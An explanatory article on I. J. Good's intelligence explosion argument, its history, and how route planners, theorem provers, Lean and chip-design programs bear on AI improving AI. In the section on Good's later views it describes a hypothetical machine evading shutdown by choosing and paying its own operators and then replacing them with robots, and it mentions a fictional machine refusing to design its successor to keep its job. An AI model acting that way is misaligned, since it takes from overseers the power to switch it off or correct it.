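# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument, and whether machines that excel at narrow tasks could speed up their own improvement

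## What Good argued and what his terms mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical chain of events in which people build a machine that can design better machines, those machines design better ones still, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) named the idea in 1965 and set out its most quoted formulation in a single paragraph. His argument remains the usual starting point for debates about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could advance once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

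Good worked for years with codebreaking machines, which outdid people at one intellectual task, before he wrote about a machine that would outdo them at all such tasks. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked with Alan Turing, a founder of the theory of computation. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from the university where he taught from 1967, Good drew on this work for some of his later contributions to Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, lists him among seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, an electronic codebreaking computer, in 1943. After the war he researched early computers at Manchester, returned to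 government codebreaking until 1959 and briefly worked as a consultant to IBM.

### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, devoted most of his pages to a theory of memory and meaning in the brain. The famous paragraph comes early, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
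2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile.

This is all the proof Good wrote down. He had no doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, but in his conclusions he called it "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century.

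Quotations of Good's argument often drop the condition in its last step, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, James Barrat points out that this wording is odd, since Good seems to have assumed that people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself.

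Good also discussed a science fiction story he had read, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this was no great obstacle, since such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. His argument for an intelligence explosion therefore applies equally well to a series of successor machines and to one machine that keeps improving itself.

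### What the quotations leave out

The paper opens with the claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good did not argue for this at length, and the nearest he came was a half-joking estimate of the machine's value. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that the value could instead be negative, since the machine might also make the human race redundant. Barrat reads the opening line as a response to the nuclear arms race, with Good hoping that better thinking would rescue people from problems too complex for them.

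B. V. Bowden, a computing pioneer, said on British television in August 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could, at double the cost, build an ultraintelligent one. On that view, human-level machines would be a brief stage on the way to ultraintelligent ones.

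The factor of two is important because the argument uses it to get from a machine about as intelligent as a person to one far more intelligent, and Good offered no calculation for it. The best support in the paper is indirect. Good expected computers' pulses to become about a million times as fast as the brain's. But he also stressed that the brain does far more things at once than any computer of his day, so we can't work out a price from the speed advantage.

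His picture of the machine itself has aged better than his arithmetic. Good did not expect programmers to write intelligence out rule by rule. He expected a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and it would need great facility with ordinary language. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn from text and, in part, from reinforcement. (Nobody connects the artificial neurons by microminiature radio transmitters, which was another of his suggestions.)

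Good thought that until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and machines would perform the best intellectual feats together, in a very close relationship that others called "symbiotic" and he preferred to call "biomechanical". The machine would contribute speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person would contribute imagination. He thought this division of labour could change, since much of what takes imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master, and a large part of imagination in chess can become routine for a program too. He guessed that by about 1980 the achievements of such partnerships would encourage donors to pay for further development on a large scale. This amounts to a slower feedback loop that still includes people, in which limited machines help people to do impressive things, the results attract money, and the money pays for better machines.

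### Earlier versions of the idea

Good had been moving towards the argument since at least 1951, and he changed his description of the machine that sets off the explosion from one version to the next. In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) assessed a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good remarked that a machine so nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, could become "a modern oracle". He made a single skill the threshold, writing that a machine would probably go from inferior to a man to superior to him if it "could do its own programming".

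Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, described ways machines might learn. He thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. He expected this to take longer than Good did. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article critical of alarm about AI, quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote".

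lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the web forum LessWrong, finds an even closer forerunner in the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1949 von Neumann described a critical size for automata, meaning self-operating machines. Below it, an automaton can build only simpler automata than itself. Above it, each can build others that are more complex and more capable, and the process "can become explosive". Von Neumann was concerned with machines that build machines, whatever their purpose. Good applied the thought to intelligence.

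Good made the argument in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, which IBM issued as a report the next year. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. On the last page, Good argued that once somebody has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would need to work. He thought that whether the result was a utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would arrive in 20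 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years.

On the same page, Good first considered what less capable machines would contribute. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore attached special importance to simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, the line of work that had produced programs for checkers, chess and geometry. In 1959 he valued such limited programs mainly because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. By 1965 he expected close work between people and machines to help pay for the explosion.

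Good later gave a longer account in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), published in an anthology of speculative ideas that he edited. He reasoned that the main difficulty lies in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but a further "small percentage increase" in cost would produce one that matched a baby Newton or better. People could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it work on a bigger and much more economical successor. Good expected science to then develop explosively, with major advances every month in medicine and other pressing fields, and thought human scientists might have to take a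 lesser role.

His guess for the date was 1978. In 1962 he estimated that the last step, from an ordinary infant to a genius, would add a few per cent to the cost. Three years later he estimated that going from ordinary ability to ultraintelligence would double it. He gave no derivation for either figure, and the difference between them suggests that neither is very reliable.

Good's 1962 essay, unlike his 1965 paragraph, considers that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling. Machines would then be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but their work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The hope of an explosive development would then rest on specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. In a note he raised a possible cause for one: a brain, real or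 artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run. He found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more plausible, including that a bigger head would make people top-heavy. One of the book's editors added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. More intelligence would not necessarily remove this limit, because it lies in the problems themselves.

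### His later views

In 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good rejected the suggestion that people could control a machine simply by switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and select older men with no worries about losing their jobs; later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians, and he called for an association to consider the implications. In 1982 he suggested that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to answer the questions that designing an ethical machine seems to raise, since philosophers had failed to settle them in 2,500 years. This idea is riskier, because it works only if the machine is already docile.

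By 1998 he appears to have given up hope of that. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year, and he wrote an autobiographical note in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's long-time assistant. In it Good recalled his opening line about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people "lemmings". The evidence for this reversal is one unpublished document, though Good wrote it himself. In the lines Barrat quotes, Good changes his mind about the outcome but does not withdraw his claim that machines would come to design better machines.

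### Recursive self-improvement, explosions and narrow systems

Later writers have separated several ideas that Good combined. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help more with building the next ones. The term covers processes that accelerate, hold steady or fade. Some writers reserve the term for a more complete form. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines full recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors "with minimal human guidance", and reports that the industry has not reached it. People still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

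An intelligence explosion, in the usual loose sense, occurs when AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Good's usage was even looser. In a note to his 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, a definition that doesn't specify a growth curve.

Stricter senses of "intelligence explosion" specify a pattern of growth. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), distinguishes singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model, from growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling of some measure of machine ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit inside two years, and the growth is singular.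 If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, growth still outpaces any exponential, but the total time increases without limit, so the measure stays finite at every date. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so a singular curve can describe actual events only until something stops the growth. A person can believe in an explosion in the loose sense and reject both of the strict ones.

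A narrow system is a program that performs well on one well-defined kind of task and cannot do others. Good knew of several, including programs that played draughts or proved elementary geometry theorems. By contrast, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans at every intellectual activity, but the step from the definition to the explosion relies only on its skill at designing machines. A machine that designed superbly but wrote poor poetry would not meet the definition, yet the inference would still apply to it. Earlier versions of the argument required less of the machine. In the 1951 version it had to do its own programming, and in the 1959 version it had to be "good enough" to design a better machine.

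Good may have had a reason for defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. In the 1965 paper, he thought it "very possible" that natural language, or something like it, is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination, and he wanted an instructor to be able to teach the machine in ordinary words. If inventing better machines requires such broad abilities, no narrow program could take over the work, and the argument loses little by using so broad a definition. But machine design may also divide into parts, some of which a program can do better than any engineer without understanding anything else. Good's definition leaves open whether such programs, working with people or with one another, could start the same cycle of machines designing better machines.

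## How machines came to beat people at route finding and theorem proving

Programs outdo people at finding the shortest route on a map and, more recently, at proving some kinds of theorem. Researchers found an exact method for route finding in the 1950s. Programs began proving theorems in the same decade, but they took about seventy years to reach problems that mathematicians care about, and the programs that reached them are not narrow in the way a route planner is.

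### Shortest routes on a map

A route planner stores a road network as a graph, a set of points (junctions) joined by links (roads), each with a travel time. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the basic method for finding the fastest route in 1959. The program keeps the best time found so far from the start to each junction. At every step it takes the junction with the smallest provisional time, makes that time final, and checks whether going through this junction gives a faster route to its neighbours.

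Suppose two-way roads connect five towns, with these travel times in minutes: A–B 4, A–C 2, B–C 1, B–D 5, C–D 8, C–E 10 and D–E 2. A driver wants to go from A to E.

| Town made final | Best time to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 minutes) | 4 | 2 | unknown | unknown |
| C (2 minutes) | 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| B (3 minutes) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| D (8 minutes) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| E (10 minutes) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

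The direct road from A to B takes 4 minutes, but the detour through C takes only 3, so the program lowers B's time when it reaches C. The fastest route to E is A–C–B–D–E, at 10 minutes. A–C–E takes 12 minutes, even though it uses two roads instead of four. The program can safely treat the smallest provisional time as final because any other route to that town would first pass through a town at least as many minutes from the start, and no road has a negative travel time.

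Dijkstra's method is correct but slow on a continent-sized map. In a 2015 survey of route-planning methods, Hannah Bast and colleagues reported that it took about two seconds per query on a road network of Western Europe with about 18 million junctions, and examined about nine million of them. A later method, contraction hierarchies, took about a tenth of a millisecond and examined fewer than 300.

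Contraction hierarchies are fast because the program does most of the computation before anyone asks for a route. It removes junctions one at a time, the least important first, and adds a shortcut wherever a removal would otherwise lengthen a shortest route. Removing C from the example requires one shortcut, a 3-minute link between A and B, and the distances between the remaining towns stay the same. When a driver asks for a route, the program searches from both ends at once and moves only towards more important junctions, so the two searches soon meet. It then replaces the shortcuts with the real roads they represent. The preparation takes minutes, and the result can be reused for any number of queries.

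With only five towns, a patient person with a pencil would find the same route as a machine. The machine's advantage is that it can apply the method to millions of junctions without error, and that the method guarantees the best route. But the guarantee holds only for the map, so a local taxi driver may well do better if the map doesn't show that a bridge is closed.

### Finding a way without a map

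A robot in an unfamiliar building has no graph to search, so it has to build a map from its sensors while working out where it is on that map. An error about its position distorts the map, and a distorted map leads to further position errors. The robot also has to decide where to look next and whether the floor ahead will bear its weight. Dijkstra's method can plan a path through the area it has already mapped, which is the easier part of the job.

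Robots can find their way without a map to some extent. In 2021 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its Subterranean Challenge in a course of tunnels, caves and underground rooms that the teams had not seen. Each team had one human supervisor for its robots, and the two best teams each located 23 of 40 hidden objects. We can't tell from that score how the robots compared with people, and it is too old to settle how they compare in 2026. Driverless taxis are a more familiar success, but Waymo, which runs the best-known service, makes detailed maps of a city before its cars carry passengers there. The evidence that machines beat people is therefore much stronger for planning a route on a map than for finding a way without one.

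Good's 1962 essay contains a hint of this difference. He thought a lizard's intelligence would be very hard to reproduce, but noted that the lizard was "totally unable to play draughts". The draughts programs of his day could not find their way through unfamiliar undergrowth, as a lizard can.

### The first theorem provers

A formal proof is a chain of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. To find a proof, a program has to search for a chain that ends in the desired theorem. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which worked mostly backwards. It looked for a statement that would imply the theorem, then one that would imply that statement, until it reached one already known. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead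 and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was shorter than theirs.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which he built at IBM a few years later, used a diagram to cut down the search. If two angles were clearly unequal in the diagram, the program did not try to prove them equal, much as a pupil rules out an approach after glancing at the figure.

Good chose a computer program's geometry proof to answer a cliché he often heard at conferences, that a computer "will do only what it is programmed to do". The theorem states that if the sides OA and OB of a triangle AOB are equal, the angles at A and B are equal too. The usual school proof draws an extra line from O to the base and compares the two halves. The program instead compared the triangle AOB with the same triangle read in the opposite order, BOA, without drawing any extra line. OA equals OB, OB equals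 OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the two triangles are congruent and the angle at A must equal the angle at B.

Good gave this proof as an example of one better than the programmers would have thought of themselves. Pappus of Alexandria had found it in antiquity, but nobody had put it into the program. The rule for congruent triangles doesn't require the two triangles to be different, so a program that applies the rule literally may compare a triangle with itself, which few people would think of doing. The example therefore answers the cliché, though it is weak evidence of imagination. Good conceded that the programs had not yet produced much "really original 'thought'".

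This approach failed on longer proofs because the number of possible chains grows so quickly. If a program has ten steps to choose from at each point and the proof is twenty steps long, there are 10²⁰ chains. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. A prover can also generate new statements forever, whereas a road map has a fixed number of junctions. No method of theorem proving can offer the kind of guarantee that Dijkstra's algorithm does, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether it has a proof.

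Programs got further on problems that suited them. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Able mathematicians failed to settle the question for about sixty years. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, searched for about eight days and found a proof that they are enough, which people could check by hand. EQP was a narrow system because it worked only with equations, and much of the mathematics that people care about doesn't come in that form.

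### How a computer checks a proof

Checking a proof can be hard even for experts. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 that they had proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were only 99% sure of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, a project that ran from 2003 to 2014.

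Most of this work now happens in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft. For example, to prove in Lean that the square of any odd number 2k + 1 is odd, a program has to supply a whole number m for which (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1. If it proposes m = 2k² + k, Lean rejects the step, because 2m + 1 is then 4k² + 2k + 1, while the square is 4k² + 4k + 1. If it proposes m = 2k² + 2k, the two sides agree and Lean accepts the proof, regardless of how the program found m.

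A large, flexible part of Lean translates what the user writes, including abbreviations, into elementary logical steps, and a small part, the kernel, checks those steps. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in their lecture notes, *Lean*, that this arrangement suits AI because the user must trust the kernel but not the person or program that wrote the proof. A language model can produce a thousand plausible but wrong arguments without doing harm if the kernel rejects them all.

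The kernel is still software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. Lean's developers have since fixed it. The general remedy is to run the same proof through several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written these kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

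### Learning from the checker

A reliable checker can also act as a teacher. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, used Lean in this way:

1. A language model translates a large stock of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, to serve as exercises.
2. A neural network proposes steps towards a proof or a disproof of each statement.
3. Lean accepts or rejects each step and returns what remains to be proved.
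4. When a whole proof passes, training adjusts the network so that it proposes steps like these more often.
5. The improved network tries again, and can now solve harder exercises.

A faulty translation in the first step does little harm, because the result is usually still a definite statement that the network can try to prove or disprove. People also don't need to write model solutions.

DeepMind had used a similar cycle in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical forum post written before AlphaZero, asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. A commenter later replied that this had since happened. A program can practise chess or theorem proving without a human judge because the rules of chess determine who has won and Lean checks whether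 a proof is valid.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, AlphaProof and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems, which would have earned a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists the *Nature* paper on this result under November 2025. It also lists a result by another program, AxiomProver, which solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates.

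### Research mathematics in 2026

Contest problems have known solutions, so the natural next test was the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, many of them still unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, replied that "open" on the site only meant that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

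Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) correctly announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Epoch, a research organisation that measures AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the unsolved Erdős problems he considered significant and difficult, and he picked 68. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, limited to 300 dollars and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that passed Lean's checks. The models had no internet access, but they could use an offline collection of papers and a computer algebra program.

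A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the number of problems it had solved at least once to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of that money went on failed attempts, because nobody could tell beforehand which problems Astra would solve.

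A score of 3% on these problems is low but impressive, because mathematicians had not solved any of the 68, and Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before. The score probably understates what the model can do, because Epoch required every answer in Lean. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the prose version could cite.

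OpenAI's own results look far more abundant, but they are harder to assess. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of results from a model the company had not yet made public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems given to the model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, and nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. There was about one group of results for every eleven problems, but this is not a success rate, because some results are only partial.

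According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Problems surfaced in the manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and, on 7 October, withdrew three others because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

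Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much the model's ability contributed to the 372 groups and how much the choice of questions did.

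### What a Lean proof settles

OpenAI's most famous result had come a month earlier, when *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, together with a Lean version. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had seen their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. If the allegation is true, people contributed more to the proof than the announcement suggests.

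Lean certifies the argument in the code, which may not match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team showed that the two did not match in this case. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

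The same article covers OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, which included a claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires proving both that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the claim on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof, which OpenAI had still not released.

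The most thorough check so far followed ten days later. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that governs how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude model, and he released it as 17 million lines of Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics certified the proof within a day, on four grounds:

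- The statement is the right one. It was already in the shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

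The communities' post shows that people outside Alpöge's team confirmed that the statement was the real problem, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that no outsider had.

Alpöge chose the approach to the proof and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the hypothesis is true before anyone can explain why.

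### Why skill at one task does not carry over

Route finding and theorem proving both have a precise goal and a quick way to check success. Lean's kernel checks proofs. Routes can be checked using the final times from Dijkstra's method, which in the example are 0 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C, 8 for D and 10 for E. The times at the two ends of a road must not differ by more than the road's travel time. B and D, for instance, differ by 5, and the road between them takes 5 minutes. If this holds for all seven roads, no route from A to E can take less than 10 minutes, because no single road can raise the time by more than its own travel time. The check takes seven subtractions and doesn't require repeating the search.

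If a program can check results quickly, it can try a great many possibilities and discard the failures without human help, and a learning program can practise on its own. Engineers use the same approach in chip design, where a program can calculate the length of the wiring in any proposed layout.

But the goal and the check are specific to the task. A route planner contains junctions, travel times and a procedure for updating them, none of which helps answer a question about prime numbers. In principle, a programmer could treat theorem proving as route finding, with statements as towns and logical steps as roads. Dijkstra's method would then apply, but without the finite, ready-made map that makes route planning fast.

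A small change to the task can make the skill useless. Suppose the driver wants the shortest round trip through twenty towns instead of the shortest way between two. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ such trips, and Dijkstra's method does not find the best one. Other programs handle this problem well in practice, but they use different methods, which people had to invent.

The forum poster who raised the question about chess accepted that expert programs beat people within their narrow range, but argued that a collection of them would not add up to a general system and that nobody could combine them efficiently into one coherent agent. A commenter objected that nobody was proposing to combine them. The objection is fair, because a narrow program can help to improve machines without being part of any agent, as long as people bring it the right problems. People then still do the general part of the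 work, which is to decide what to optimise and how to state the problem.

OpenAI's October release suggests that skill can be uneven even within mathematics. It contained proofs that passed the checks of Lean, a program that tests whether an argument is valid, and papers that specialists could not read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. No program comparable to Lean can test whether an explanation is clear or a question is worth asking.

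### Today's provers are no longer narrow

EQP could only derive equations from equations. Most of the systems behind the 2026 results are general models, which also converse, summarise documents and write software. These include all five models in Epoch's test and the Claude model that Alpöge used.

Writing a proof in Lean is a form of programming, so skill with code and skill with proofs now overlap. In the talk *Lean*, the language's creator, De Moura (2026), gave an example from early that year. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that the code is correct for every possible input. De Moura said nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

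The argument that skill does not carry over therefore applies to Dijkstra's method and EQP, but not necessarily to these models. One network now does several things that used to require separate programs, and practice at one may improve it at another. Companies hope it will. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that firms invest in this field because they see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. That explains the investment, but it isn't evidence that the precision carries over to tasks without a checker.

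Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, is still a narrow system that only verifies logical steps. General models depend on it whenever their proofs are too long for people to read.

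## How narrow programs have improved computers and AI systems

Engineers have used narrow programs to design computers since the 1960s, and similar programs now help to improve AI systems. This always involves some feedback, because a faster computer speeds up every program that runs on it, including the ones that helped to design it. Good's argument depends on a stronger kind of feedback, in which each machine designs the next one, and does so better than its predecessor did. A program that helps people to build something else does not create this kind of feedback, however useful it is.

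### Wiring chips and checking them

In 1961 C. Y. Lee of Bell Labs published a way to find the shortest path for a wire across a crowded board. The program divides the board into squares. It writes 0 in the starting square, 1 in every free square next to it, 2 in every free square next to those, and so on until the numbers reach the target. It then traces the path back from the target, each time moving to a square with the next lower number. This is Dijkstra's method on a map where every road takes the same time. In the example below, an existing wire blocks most of the third column.

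| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | blocked | | |
| 0 (start) | 1 | blocked | 7 (target) | |
| 1 | 2 | blocked | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The shortest detour runs along the bottom row and takes seven steps instead of three. But the guarantee covers only one wire at a time. Each finished wire is an obstacle to later ones, so the last few may have no path left. PathFinder, which Larry McMurchie and Carl Ebeling published in 1995 for reprogrammable chips, lets wires overlap at first. It then raises the penalty for using each overcrowded stretch and reroutes the wires until none overlap.

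Engineers decide what a router should connect and what counts as a good connection. Better chips let the router handle larger designs, but its method stays the same until a person thinks of a better one.

Chip designers began using theorem provers because testing can't cover enough cases. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. A lookup table lacked five entries, and Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips. Around the same time, J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used the theorem prover ACL2 to check the division routine of AMD's K5 processor. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal proof had replaced most of the usual testing for the part of the Core i7 that carries out instructions.

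A prover can also check a redesigned circuit. It joins the old and new circuits so that a single output is 1 whenever their results differ, then tries to prove that no input can produce a 1. If it succeeds, the new circuit can safely replace the old one. The prover doesn't propose the redesign, and people write the specification of what the chip should do. But it makes major changes easy to check, which matters more when another program is proposing them.

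### The dispute over AlphaChip

Chip designers must place the large components before a router can lay the wires. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a neural network that does this, which Google later named AlphaChip. The network places memory blocks one at a time, a conventional program fills in the smaller parts, and a formula written by the researchers scores the layout by estimated wire length and crowding. They reported that it matched or beat human experts in under six hours, while the experts needed months. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains neural networks, and says that for a recent one it placed 25 blocks with 6.2% less wire than the experts' layouts.

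Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and tested it on public designs. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps, both mostly outperformed it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the San Diego group had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Igor Markov, another critic, who worked for a company that sells rival software, objected that Google had never shown the method outperforming alternatives on designs outsiders could inspect.

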